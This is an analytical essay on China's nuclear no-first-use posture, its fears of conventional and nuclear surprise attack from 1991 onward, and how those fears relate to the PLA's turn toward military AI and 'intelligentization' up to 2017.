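# Fear of surprise attack and China's development of military AI

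## China's nuclear strategy and the problem of a surprise attack

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are building artificial intelligence into their weapons, sensors and command systems. One explanation is that the PLA wants AI partly because it fears a surprise attack that it would detect too late or could not survive. China has a much smaller nuclear force than the United States and promises not to use it first, so in a nuclear war it would have to detect an attack, survive it and strike back. Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, argued this in *Fear of False Negatives* in 2018, based on a review of Chinese technical writings. Competing explanations include China's wish to overtake the United States, its preparation for war over Taiwan, and its leaders' distrust of their own officers.

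### No first use and the second strike

China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964 and has pledged ever since never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. The government repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper, with no conditions on time or circumstance. Some doubt the pledge. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2021 that he could drive a truck through the policy. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, weighed such doubts against Chinese forces and texts and concluded that China still appears to follow the pledge in doctrine and in operations. Cheng also concluded that China's leaders would probably consider dropping it if they faced an existential threat.

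A state that plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation needs a second-strike capability, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) defines as the ability to launch devastating nuclear retaliation after absorbing a disarming first strike. Most of the Chinese writers surveyed in CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) argue that China need not match the size of the US arsenal as long as each country remains vulnerable to the other, and many long held that a small stockpile was enough. In their view, this mutual vulnerability has also allowed China to keep its no-first-use pledge. But it depends on American restraint, because the United States, as the stronger side, could undermine it by acquiring the means to destroy China's retaliatory forces or block their strike.

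### First-strike uncertainty

Wu Riqiang, who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China has relied on first-strike uncertainty, meaning an attacker's doubt that it could destroy every weapon able to retaliate. This standard for how much retaliation China must be able to promise differs from American practice. Wu treats first-strike uncertainty as a probability that stood just above zero after China's 1964 nuclear test and rises towards 100 per cent, or assured retaliation, as the force improves.

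Assured retaliation is a demanding standard because some weapons must survive even a surprise attack, with no early warning and the force at its ordinary peacetime readiness. Wu lists four ways to meet it: build a very large number of weapons, keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times, hold missiles in silos ready to launch on warning, or keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random. In 2013 China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, and kept its mobile launchers in garrisons or tunnels. Its posture depended on what Wu calls strategic warning, meaning signs that an enemy was preparing to attack. Crews could then disperse the missiles to hidden sites and fit the warheads, but without such signs they might not have time. The Chinese force was therefore particularly vulnerable to surprise,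 which its leaders accepted because they put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability.

China relied partly on concealment to protect its missiles from a surprise attack. American and allied aircraft flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against taking comfort from this, since the United States watches China's missiles in peacetime far more closely than it watched Iraq's.

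An attacker's doubt that it can escape retaliation must also be large enough to deter it. In 1969, five years after China's first test, the Soviet Union still made nuclear threats against it. Wu estimates that Washington and Moscow began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, once it had deployed the DF-3 intermediate-range missile. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) models nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010, and finds China's retaliation "far from assured" in every case. Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. The result may also mean that any improvement in an attacker's reconnaissance could greatly weaken China's deterrent, because its ability to retaliate is already so uncertain.

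A small missile force is more vulnerable than a large one to improvements in an attacker's reconnaissance. If each missile has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 missiles survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 200 missiles it exceeds 99.9 per cent. If better reconnaissance cuts each missile's chance to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one survives falls to 18 per cent for the small force and 87 per cent for the large one. In practice the chances are not independent. A new method of spotting camouflaged launchers could expose many of them at once, so extra missiles of the same kind would protect China less than calculated here.

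### The size of the forces

China has never published the size of its arsenal. The estimates below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| | Deployed warheads | Usable stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 34 | 620 | 620 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
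| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |

The American stockpile is about six times the size of the Chinese one, and the gap in deployed warheads is far wider. The figure of 34 is the least certain in the table because it rests partly on private remarks by US officials about submarine patrols. The total of 620 also needs care because it includes warheads made for missiles that China is still fielding. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count these warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* because they can reproduce the US Defense Department's estimate of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos. The Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

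China's nuclear force therefore no longer fully matches Wu's description. China has more warheads, and its new silos and warning sensors could support a launch before an enemy's warheads arrive. But it still stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles.

### Who gives the order

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, has authority over China's nuclear weapons and is chaired by Xi Jinping. The Rocket Force operates the land-based missiles but does not decide whether to use them. According to a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, cited in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a nuclear order would most likely pass directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

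Such an order travels through a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links used to detect an attack and order nuclear use. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear command control and communications NC3 in Asia Pacific* describes NC3 as a combination of people, hardware and software, much of which the older nuclear states inherited from before the digital era. China's system reflects the priorities that Wu identified. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, ranks strict control by the top leaders as its first aim and the system's own survival as its second. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's recent purges of senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, are a reason to doubt that he would hand warheads over to the military in normal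 times.

Militaries can use AI in many parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) besides the decision to launch. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, mentions uses from processing early-warning data to autonomous targeting, all of which are possible while people remain in the decision-making process. A promise to keep a human in control of nuclear use therefore still allows a state to automate most of the system.

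### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can fail to report a real attack (a false negative) or report an attack when none is under way (a false positive, or false alarm).

Missed launches and false alarms are linked because sensors detect heat or radar echoes, and someone has to set the level at which a signal counts as a missile. Setting the level low helps the system catch faint or unusual launches, but it also makes the system report more harmless events, such as sunlight reflected from clouds. Raising it makes false alarms rarer but increases the chance of missing a real launch. To reduce both kinds of error, a state needs better information, either from another sensor or from software that is better at telling a missile from a reflection. Much of the appeal of machine learning for early warning is that it could provide such software.

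Whether a false alarm or a missed attack is worse depends on how a government would respond to a warning. If it plans to retaliate only after nuclear weapons have exploded, a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary dispersal of launchers, while a missed attack may destroy them. If it plans to fire before the enemy's warheads land, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If China launched on a false alarm, it would also have used nuclear weapons first, even if its leaders believed they were under attack.

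In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom judge that the PLA prioritizes fast reaction and seeks technical remedies for false alarms rather than political or regulatory safeguards that might slow a response. They acknowledge that no one outside China can say with high confidence what checks it requires before a launch.

### Three different fears

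"Surprise attack" covers several dangers, and they do not lead to the same uses of AI.

Conventional weapons also threaten China's nuclear forces. A precise non-nuclear missile can destroy a launcher in its garrison or, as Wu points out, block the entrance of a tunnel and trap the missiles inside. China's no-first-use pledge permits a nuclear reply only to a nuclear attack, so Chinese leaders would have to accept the loss without nuclear retaliation or break the pledge. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) argues that threats to China's ability to retaliate may push it to enlarge its nuclear force, or to abandon its strategy for something like launch on warning, which the paper classes as a first-use posture.

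A nuclear first strike is the older danger, and American policy gives Chinese planners some reason to fear it. According to Brookings (2019), the United States has strongly resisted acknowledging that it and China are mutually vulnerable, and has sought capabilities for damage limitation, or reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do. The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China with a first strike, but Wu replies that they assumed perfect intelligence.

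The newest fear is of an opponent whose AI sees and decides faster. Saalman finds Chinese experts worried that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, even as China pursues many of the capabilities these experts study in the United States. This fear is the hardest to distinguish from ordinary military competition, because an army would want to see and decide faster in a conventional battle over Taiwan even if its nuclear weapons were not in danger.

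Richter and Tom find that PLA writers treat Chinese research on detecting stealth aircraft and cruise missiles mainly as a means of air and missile defence. This makes the research better evidence of concern about those aircraft and missiles than of a plan to launch on warning, even though it can look like preparation for rapid nuclear retaliation.

### What the evidence can show about motive

Leaders' statements and official white papers are the strongest evidence of motive, because leaders decide policy. In its November 2025 white paper, the government lists early warning, command and control, rapid response, and the survivability of its nuclear forces among the capabilities it is building. This shows that these are official aims, but not that fear produced them or that AI is the chosen means. The government also writes such papers to present China abroad as a responsible nuclear power.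 Cheng considers Xi's own reasons for the nuclear build-up a mystery to Western audiences and perhaps even to Chinese officials.

PLA textbooks show what military institutions teach their officers to expect, but the Rocket Force and its predecessor, the Second Artillery, carry out nuclear strategy rather than make it. The textbooks are also easy to misread. The American scholar Thomas Christensen found in a 2004 textbook, *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, advice to use nuclear capability as a threat against a strong enemy, which suggests an appetite for coercion. Wu translates the term used there as "anti-nuclear-deterrence", meaning resistance to another state's nuclear threats, which suggests a fear of being coerced.

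Procurement notices, in which PLA units invite suppliers to bid, are evidence of middling strength. They can show that a unit is willing to pay for an idea, and when, but not that a working system exists. They also seldom explain why the unit wants it. Software that identifies objects in satellite images, for example, may serve to warn of an attack on China or to find ships near Taiwan.

Journal articles are plentiful and often the most explicit sources about fear, but they are further removed from decisions. In the mid-1990s the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston used Chinese strategic writings to argue that China was moving towards limited deterrence, a more ambitious strategy than simple retaliation. Sixteen years later Wu saw no substantial change in posture, and he blamed such readings on the common assumption that whatever a PLA officer publishes indicates policy. In partial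 defence of these sources, Cheng notes that China restricts discussion of nuclear matters, so a view that appears in print may be one the leadership can tolerate. Technical papers are difficult to interpret for a further reason. Anyone who designs a sensor worries about missed detections, so an engineer who writes about them may be describing a routine problem rather than a national anxiety.

Foreign intelligence assessments are often the best source on what China has built but the weakest on its reasons for building it. Governments rarely publish the evidence behind these assessments, and Kristensen and colleagues caution that they can reflect institutional bias and worst-case thinking. In 1984, the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999, it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon put the number that year at a little over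 200.

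## Precision weapons and the fear of a non-nuclear first strike, 1991–2014

Chinese strategists feared a disarming attack with conventional weapons well before AI mattered to them. The fear grew out of the wars the United States fought from 1991 onwards, in which satellites, data networks and guided weapons let American forces find and destroy targets faster than the PLA could.

### Lessons of the Gulf War

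In March 1991, days after the Gulf War ended, the Central Military Commission had the whole PLA study it. The commission concluded that advanced technology now decided battles, that China's next war would probably resemble this one, and that the PLA was not ready for it. Jiang Zemin, who led the Communist Party and chaired the commission, admitted that June that China lagged far behind in weapons and that in some areas the gap was growing. Thirty years later, the South China Morning Post reported that observers regard the war as a "psychological nuclear attack" on China. In January 1993, Jiang announced a new military strategy of preparing for local wars under high-technology conditions. He warned that a state without such technology would be in a "passive position" as soon as war broke out.

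NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 turned the PLA's attention to networks. Kania (2025) recounts in *Command Confrontation* that Chinese officers studied what the Americans called network-centric warfare, in which shared data connects sensors, commanders and weapons. During the campaign, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it an accident, but Beijing initially considered it deliberate. According to Kania, the bombing pushed China's leaders to speed up work on weapons that could offset a stronger opponent's advantages. The PLA also saw that dependence on networks made the American forces vulnerable, and it prioritized cyber and electronic warfare. In 2004, a year after the US invasion of Iraq, Jiang put informatization, the use of information technology in every part of the force, at the centre of China's military strategy.

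None of this shows by itself that China feared for its nuclear deterrent. In 1993 Chinese leaders considered their regional surroundings the safest they had ever known, and Jiang named preventing Taiwanese independence as the focus of military preparations. He wanted a force that could win a conventional war near China's coast. The same American weapons would threaten the deterrent only if they were aimed at China's small number of missile launchers and the command posts that control them.

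### How a non-nuclear first strike would work

A conventional counterforce attack is a non-nuclear strike on an enemy's nuclear weapons and command systems. To disarm China with such an attack, an attacker would have to find China's nuclear missiles, destroy most of them, and shoot down the few that China managed to launch.

The hardest part of a disarming strike is finding mobile missile launchers. Silos and command posts stay in one place, but crews can move or hide a launcher soon after it is photographed. Most of the Chinese experts Cunningham and Fravel studied thought American intelligence was too poor for such a strike, though AI-assisted tracking of launchers would later cast doubt on that judgment. A scholar at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, however, worried about aircraft that combine sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. Normally one aircraft or satellite finds a launcher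 and sends its position to another aircraft or a missile, and the delay gives the crew time to move. An aircraft that can both find and strike the launcher removes that delay.

Some Chinese experts feared that American leaders would be readier to order a strike on China's nuclear forces if it used only conventional weapons. In interviews with Cunningham and Fravel in Beijing in 2014, one expert imagined US leaders authorizing an attack on a mobile missile without knowing whether it was nuclear. Washington could also pretend to have hit nuclear missiles by mistake, and keep attacking them under that pretense until little was left of China's deterrent. Another expert suggested that the United States might hit a few nuclear weapons as a warning, presumably to force China to back down in a crisis. On this view, an attack could be useful to Washington even if much of the force survived. Sun Xiangli,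 a leading Chinese arms control expert, was less worried, arguing that forces able to survive a nuclear strike would survive a limited conventional one much more easily.

Even a handful of surviving missiles would matter, because China plans to aim its retaliation at cities, which takes fewer and less accurate weapons than an attack on military forces. Missile defence is meant to stop the few that survive, so an attack and a defence that would each fail alone can succeed together. Cunningham and Fravel estimate that roughly forty Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States in 2015. Suppose that a surprise attack could destroy 80 per cent of them and that American defences could stop ten. Thirty missiles would get through if the United States had only the defences, eight if it had only the means of attack, and none if it had both. Apart from the forty missiles, these figures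 are invented, and real defences are less predictable.

### Non-nuclear strategic weapons

Chinese writers use the term "non-nuclear strategic weapons" for conventional arms that could threaten a nuclear deterrent. CNA surveyed Chinese texts, mostly from 2017 to 2022, and found that their authors count a non-nuclear capability as strategic if it can undermine the other side's deterrent or do as much damage as a nuclear strike. Their examples include precision missiles, cyber and space weapons, and missile defences, which qualify because they can block retaliation. According to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University attributed this threat to deterrents in 2018 to advances in precision guidance and information networks since the Cold War.

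Kulacki (2024) points out in *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy* that Chinese military texts also call China's own conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons "strategic", so a Chinese plan to speed up "strategic deterrent capabilities" need not refer to nuclear warheads. The term may have had a narrower meaning at the end of this period. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that the Academy of Military Science published in December 2013, gave a strategic role only to the nuclear missiles of the Second Artillery (now the Rocket Force) and treated its conventional missiles as weapons for fighting a war.

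### Prompt strike and missile defence

Conventional Prompt Global Strike was an American programme to develop non-nuclear weapons that could hit a target anywhere in the world within an hour. Under President George W. Bush, planners considered putting conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles. *Prompt Global Strike*, Saalman's April 2014 study, explains that research shifted to boost-glide weapons because an opponent who saw a Trident coming could not tell whether it was nuclear and might respond as if it were. A rocket carries a boost-glide weapon up and releases it to glide through the upper atmosphere at hypersonic speed, more than five times the speed of sound.

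The 2013 textbook states the Chinese fear directly. Thirty-five military scholars wrote it to educate PLA officers, and in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, Kulacki (2015) argues that this makes it more candid than a white paper. The scholars warned that once the American programme produced a usable weapon, a conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles would put China in a "passive position", the phrase Jiang had used in 1993, and weaken its deterrent.

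Chinese experts disagreed about how serious a threat prompt strike was. Most did not believe it made the United States more willing or more able to attack China's nuclear forces. They ranked missile defence as the greater threat because the United States was already deploying it. They accepted that Washington wanted protection from missile attack, but most of those Cunningham and Fravel interviewed thought the missile defences in East Asia far exceeded what was needed against North Korea. The radars troubled them as much as the interceptors, since a good radar can help track Chinese missiles and tell warheads from decoys. At unofficial talks with Americans, one Chinese participant estimated that China needed a hundred more missiles than the United States had interceptors, which would mean adding a missile for every new interceptor.

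The two programmes together alarmed Beijing more than either did alone. Chinese writers often describe them as a spear and a shield, the two characters that make up the Chinese word for "contradiction". Saalman finds that these writers saw the pair as an American bid for "absolute security", meaning the freedom to strike first without fear of retaliation. In 2012 scholars affiliated with the Second Artillery's command college studied how the United States would defend its territory against missiles. They noted that its plans included attacks on missile bases, and so they saw missile defence itself as partly offensive.

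It is harder to establish how far this worry reached the people who plan China's forces. Cunningham and Fravel's interviewees confirmed that nuclear planners in the PLA's General Armaments Department expected both programmes to greatly affect the arsenal's size and operations. This is better evidence of motive than a journal article, though it is second-hand.

### A conventional attack and no first use

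In the mid-2000s, Chinese strategists debated whether to keep the no-first-use pledge, because it appears to rule out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. They had in mind a war over Taiwan in which the United States might use conventional weapons against China's nuclear forces, or against targets such as the Three Gorges Dam. The 2004 textbook *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* listed publicly lowering the nuclear threshold as one way to deter such attacks, but the leadership kept the pledge.

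Analysts still disagree about whether the pledge covers this case. Kulacki reads the 2013 textbook as ruling out a nuclear response to conventional attack, because it limits the purpose of China's deterrent to the nuclear activities of nuclear-armed states. Cunningham and Fravel's interviewees, however, indicated that the government had decided how it would respond but would not make the decision public. Some thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack had effects like those of a nuclear one, such as destroying China's ability to retaliate or spreading radiation. They were less sure about attacks on command posts, which vary in their importance to retaliation.

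The textbook passage is strong evidence of the general rule, but it does not settle the hardest case, a conventional attack on China's nuclear missiles. The textbook discusses such attacks elsewhere, but the passages that Kulacki translates describe the damage without setting out a response. The interviews address the case directly, but Cunningham and Fravel could not interview the Second Artillery's planners or operators. The experts they interviewed also had a reason to leave the question open, since an attacker who cannot rule out a nuclear reply may hold back. The textbook recommends sometimes letting people "speak with different voices" for the sake of deterrence. Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Risks and Realities of China's Nuclear Forces* attributes the doubts to a small number of Chinese analysts and notes that the official position remains unconditional.

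When China's 2013 defence white paper left out the usual sentence on no first use, foreign analysts asked whether the policy had changed. Cunningham and Fravel warn that such suspicions could encourage the United States to plan conventional strikes on China's arsenal, the danger that ambiguity about the policy was supposed to reduce.

### Mobile missiles, decoys and command automation

China's main response was to make its missiles harder to find and harder to stop. In the mid-1990s it had only about twenty missiles able to reach the continental United States, all liquid-fuelled DF-5s. Crews needed time to prepare them, during which the missiles and the fuel stores were exposed. In the mid-2000s the Second Artillery began to deploy solid-fuel DF-31 and DF-31A missiles on road-mobile launchers, which could hide in the tunnels that Wu describes. To get past missile defences, China could add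 decoys, and by 2015 it had fitted about half of its DF-5s with several warheads each.

The 2013 textbook also recommended keeping opponents uncertain about the size of China's force and the timing of its retaliation. It called for better command and control and faster reaction, and it anticipated launching missiles before an enemy's warheads exploded, which the PLA calls early warning counterstrike.

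Many of these measures originated before the fear of American precision weapons. Around 1980, when its main enemy was the Soviet Union, the PLA adopted "close defence" as a principle of force development. The term meant protecting the missile force through concealment and, later, mobility. By 2004 at the latest, PLA doctrinal texts applied the principle to surprise attacks with either nuclear or conventional weapons. American precision weapons gave China another reason to continue a programme it would probably have pursued anyway.

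The same is true of command automation, the PLA's name for using computers and communications equipment to pass on information and orders, not to make decisions. Kania traces it to 1973, 18 years before the Gulf War, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the Second Artillery. After the trial went well, the Central Military Commission extended the work to the rest of the PLA in 1978. Over the following decades, China also built a national defence communications network around buried fibre-optic cables, which are harder to cut or intercept than radio links, and added communications satellites from 1984.

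Progress was slow because China's computing and communications industries were backward. The early systems worked as demonstrations, but each part of the PLA had its own, and they could not easily share information. In the early 2000s the PLA turned to common standards and a single command platform for all the services. Separate systems would have made it hard to combine warnings from different sensors or to direct a joint campaign, so the platform was useful both for surviving a surprise attack and for fighting over Taiwan. The platform alone is not evidence of which purpose mattered more.

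### What the United States built

American officials repeatedly described prompt strike as a niche capability that would not affect the strategic balance with other countries. Beijing did not fully trust these assurances, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Views on Prompt Global Strike* (2013). Washington likewise presented its missile defences in East Asia as protection against North Korea.

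The strike programme's record up to 2014 supports the American account. The programme was still in research and development, and Saalman notes that none of the technology then receiving significant funding could have hit a target anywhere in the world within an hour. Both test flights of the HTV-2, a glider with global range, failed. Chinese analysts were not much reassured. Many believed that American military programmes never truly end, and they counted projects such as the X-37B, an unmanned space plane that had already flown, as part of the same effort. Two researchers at a Beijing engineering institute concluded after the HTV-2 failures that the United States was unlikely to give up.

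Chinese planners had some reason to look beyond the weapons the United States had already fielded, because a missile force takes many years to build and intentions can change faster. A weapon meant for a North Korean launcher could also destroy a Chinese one. But people who treat every cancelled programme as still active will keep seeing a threat whatever the United States does. The fear of prompt strike went well beyond what the United States had fielded, while the concern about missile defence was about radars and interceptors it was already deploying.

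Meanwhile, China was developing the same kinds of weapon. On 9 January 2014 it tested a hypersonic glider, which American officials called the WU-14. Saalman found more than 7,000 Chinese articles on hypersonic technology and nearly 27,000 on precision guidance, compared with about 2,000 on missile defence. These totals include research on building such weapons as well as on stopping them, so they do not measure fear. A glider that can evade American defences would help China either to retaliate or to strike first.

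The fear also appears in explanations of China's later work on AI. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, reads China's interest in swarms of unmanned craft for surveillance and combat as a sign that it worries prompt American weapons could destroy its command posts and missiles. Saalman infers this motive from equipment that would also be useful in a war over Taiwan.

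## American military AI and China's decision to compete, 2014–2017

Until about 2014, Chinese strategists worried mainly about particular American weapons. Over the next three years, some came to see AI itself as a danger, because a rival that mastered it first might make China's forces obsolete. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) reports that the PLA feared a "technological surprise attack", in which a country discovers, perhaps only after a war has begun, that its forces belong to an earlier generation. The PLA had already discovered that its own forces were outdated by watching the Gulf War.

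### The Third Offset Strategy

In November 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched an effort that became the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's strength in something else. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger armies, and from the 1970s it relied on guided weapons and stealth aircraft. The third effort was a response to the missiles, submarines and air defences that China and Russia could use to keep American forces at a distance. The Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset* opens with an American statement that both countries were modernizing to "blunt our military's technological edge". China had developed many of these weapons in response to American precision warfare.

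AI and robotics were central to the Third Offset Strategy, but not all Chinese analysts noticed this or were alarmed. Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, counts hundreds of Chinese papers on the strategy. Some analysts called it a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race on American terms. Others thought it was a hoax to hide American weakness, or a real attempt to gain lasting superiority. Fan, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, believed that Washington wanted superiority but doubted it could afford the effort. Fan expected China to develop the technologies it most needed rather than match every American programme.

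Fan's list of important American technologies includes rapid strike, hypersonic aircraft and missile defence, the same combination of offensive and defensive technologies that had worried Chinese writers before 2014. Its closest references to AI are "automated unmanned weapon systems" and "smart weapons". As late as January 2017, an experienced PLA analyst still treated the American programme as largely a continuation of earlier ones.

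In *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (2016), Peter Wood found similar variety among military and defence-industry authors. Two air force academics, Wang Peng and Shao Dan, wrote that the United States would struggle to keep its lead because technology spreads easily. Three researchers at a state-owned missile manufacturer paid more attention to machine intelligence. They argued that Russia's jamming of Ukrainian satellite navigation had pushed the United States to remedy its weakness in electronic warfare by making its systems more intelligent.

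China's drive for military innovation began before Hagel's announcement. Xi called on the PLA to "close the gap as rapidly as possible" in August 2014, more than two months earlier, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Trump Cards and Leapfrogging* (2017). Kania argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the priority that the PLA gave to innovation under Xi, which is consistent with this timeline.

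### AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. Kania (2017) explains in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that one set of neural networks judged board positions while another chose the moves. AlphaGo learned first from human experts' games and then by playing against itself, and it found tactics that human players had not anticipated.

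The PLA held high-level seminars on the AlphaGo match. By 2 April, *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, had published a summary of a workshop on AlphaGo and the use of AI in command decisions. The Strategy Bridge article cites this summary as evidence that the PLA feared another "generational gap" with the American military. This dates the fear of falling behind in AI fairly closely, although the summary records opinions rather than orders.

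PLA strategists concluded that AI could analyse and plan at the level war requires, and might surpass human commanders. One commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is limited because Go players see the whole board, take turns and obey fixed rules, while a commander works from partial and sometimes false information against an enemy who can act at any time. Some Chinese writers cautioned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose its uses according to military need.

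In August 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department went further than the seminars and called on the PLA to exploit the "tremendous potential" of AI in command, planning and decision support. It was referring to joint operations in general, not to a nuclear attack.

American research also influenced this interest in command. PLA writers had studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project of the Pentagon's research agency that tried to predict how a battle might develop and generate options so that commanders could decide faster than the enemy. Military writers in both countries describe this contest with the OODA loop, the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A force that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change. Some PLA thinkers expected AI to speed up the cycle until human minds could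 no longer keep up, a point they called a battlefield "singularity".

AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, China's leading player, at Wuzhen in eastern China in May 2017. The authorities banned websites from broadcasting the match live. Kania suggests the ban may have reflected sensitivity about Google, whose services China blocks, so it is weak evidence of alarm about AI.

### What intelligentization means

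"Intelligentization" is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and operations. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) explains that Chinese doctrine treats it as the last of three overlapping phases of modernization. Mechanization equips a force with vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them through computers, sensors and networks, and intelligentization adds software that can interpret the information and recommend or take action.

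Each phase is supposed to overcome a limit of the one before. Wang Huaimin argues in *Intrinsic logic of integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization* (2024) that the mechanized era produced the computer, which let forces develop beyond what machines alone made possible. The information era then produced AI. The PLA had a practical reason to want AI, because informatization had left it with more data than its staffs could process.

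The boundaries between the phases remain unclear. Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed informatization in the PLA's former General Staff Department, described intelligentization as a stage of the information revolution, following digitalization and networking. Bresnick thinks the official definitions are deliberately vague. Kania warned in 2017 that the PLA's services might use the term to compete for funding. If they did, a project's label would be little evidence of the threat it was meant to meet.

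### Project Maven

In April 2017 the US Defense Department created Project Maven, also called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, to have software identify objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Maven was narrower than AlphaGo but more relevant to the danger Chinese nuclear planners faced, because software that searches images faster than people can might help an attacker find hidden missiles.

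Chinese theorists also came to write about "algorithmic warfare". *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, published in 2021 by CSBA, a Washington think tank, notes the parallel with the language of Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who established Maven. The Chinese writers use the phrase more broadly, for warfare in which people and machines collaborate, so the parallel does not show that they took the idea from Maven. But they reached a similar conclusion about what AI was for, as they thought a crucial use would be "battlefield perception systems" that give commanders sets of targets.

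### The State Council's AI plan

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

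The plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that developed countries are trying to seize the initiative. It also describes a "major strategic opportunity" and aims to build China's "first-mover advantage". The State Council admitted that China still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Most of the plan deals with civilian matters such as factories, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly. Some of the pressure for it may have come from business. Li Yanhong, head of the technology company Baidu, had promoted a national "China Brain" project since 2015, and Kania thinks later government policy may partly reflect such lobbying.

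A short section of the plan on cooperation between civilian and military researchers calls for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment". Military deduction covers war-gaming, simulation and planning. The plan says almost nothing about nuclear weapons. It mentions nuclear power only to propose AI for its safe operation, and its passages on early warning deal with matters such as natural disasters and food safety. This omission proves little, because the State Council does not command China's nuclear forces and would be unlikely to discuss them in a public plan for industry. Still, the plan is not evidence that fear for the nuclear deterrent produced China's national AI policy.

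PLA officers and academics concluded from this period that the armed forces would need civilian technology. In August 2017 the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission and the science ministry issued a joint plan for sharing research. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission, called for common standards and less duplication.

### Xi's call at the 19th Party Congress

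On 18 October 2017 Xi told the 19th Party Congress, the Communist Party's five-yearly meeting, that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" (translation from Kania 2019). This committed the leadership to developing military AI. The same sentence called for better joint operations using networked information systems. Xi justified modernization by citing a global military revolution and China's security needs, but the speech's section on the armed forces did not name the United States or single out a threat to China's nuclear weapons.

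The PLA was to begin this phase before finishing the previous ones. In the same speech, Xi asked it to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020.

After the speech, Chinese writers agreed that AI would matter greatly but disagreed about how it would change war. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021) examined 52 articles from the following three years, three-quarters of them from outlets affiliated with the PLA. Most of the writers expected people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, while a minority thought machines would eventually replace them. The paper concludes that the PLA, which Xi had already ordered to speed up its work on military AI, had not reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare.

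### Overtaking on the curve

Opportunity is the main alternative to fear as an explanation for China's decision to compete. Liu Guozhi called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". The phrase comes from driving, where a driver can use a curve to pass a car that would have kept its lead on a straight road. For the PLA, the curve was a change in the technology of war. The United States had a long lead in networks and precision weapons but might not have one in AI, so China could try to overtake it without first matching everything it had built.

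This hope had some basis in 2017. Kania notes that China had published more papers on deep learning than the United States by 2014 and that Chinese teams dominated a leading image-recognition contest in 2016 and 2017. But China had far fewer people working in AI, with about 50,000 filled positions compared with 850,000 in the United States, according to LinkedIn data.

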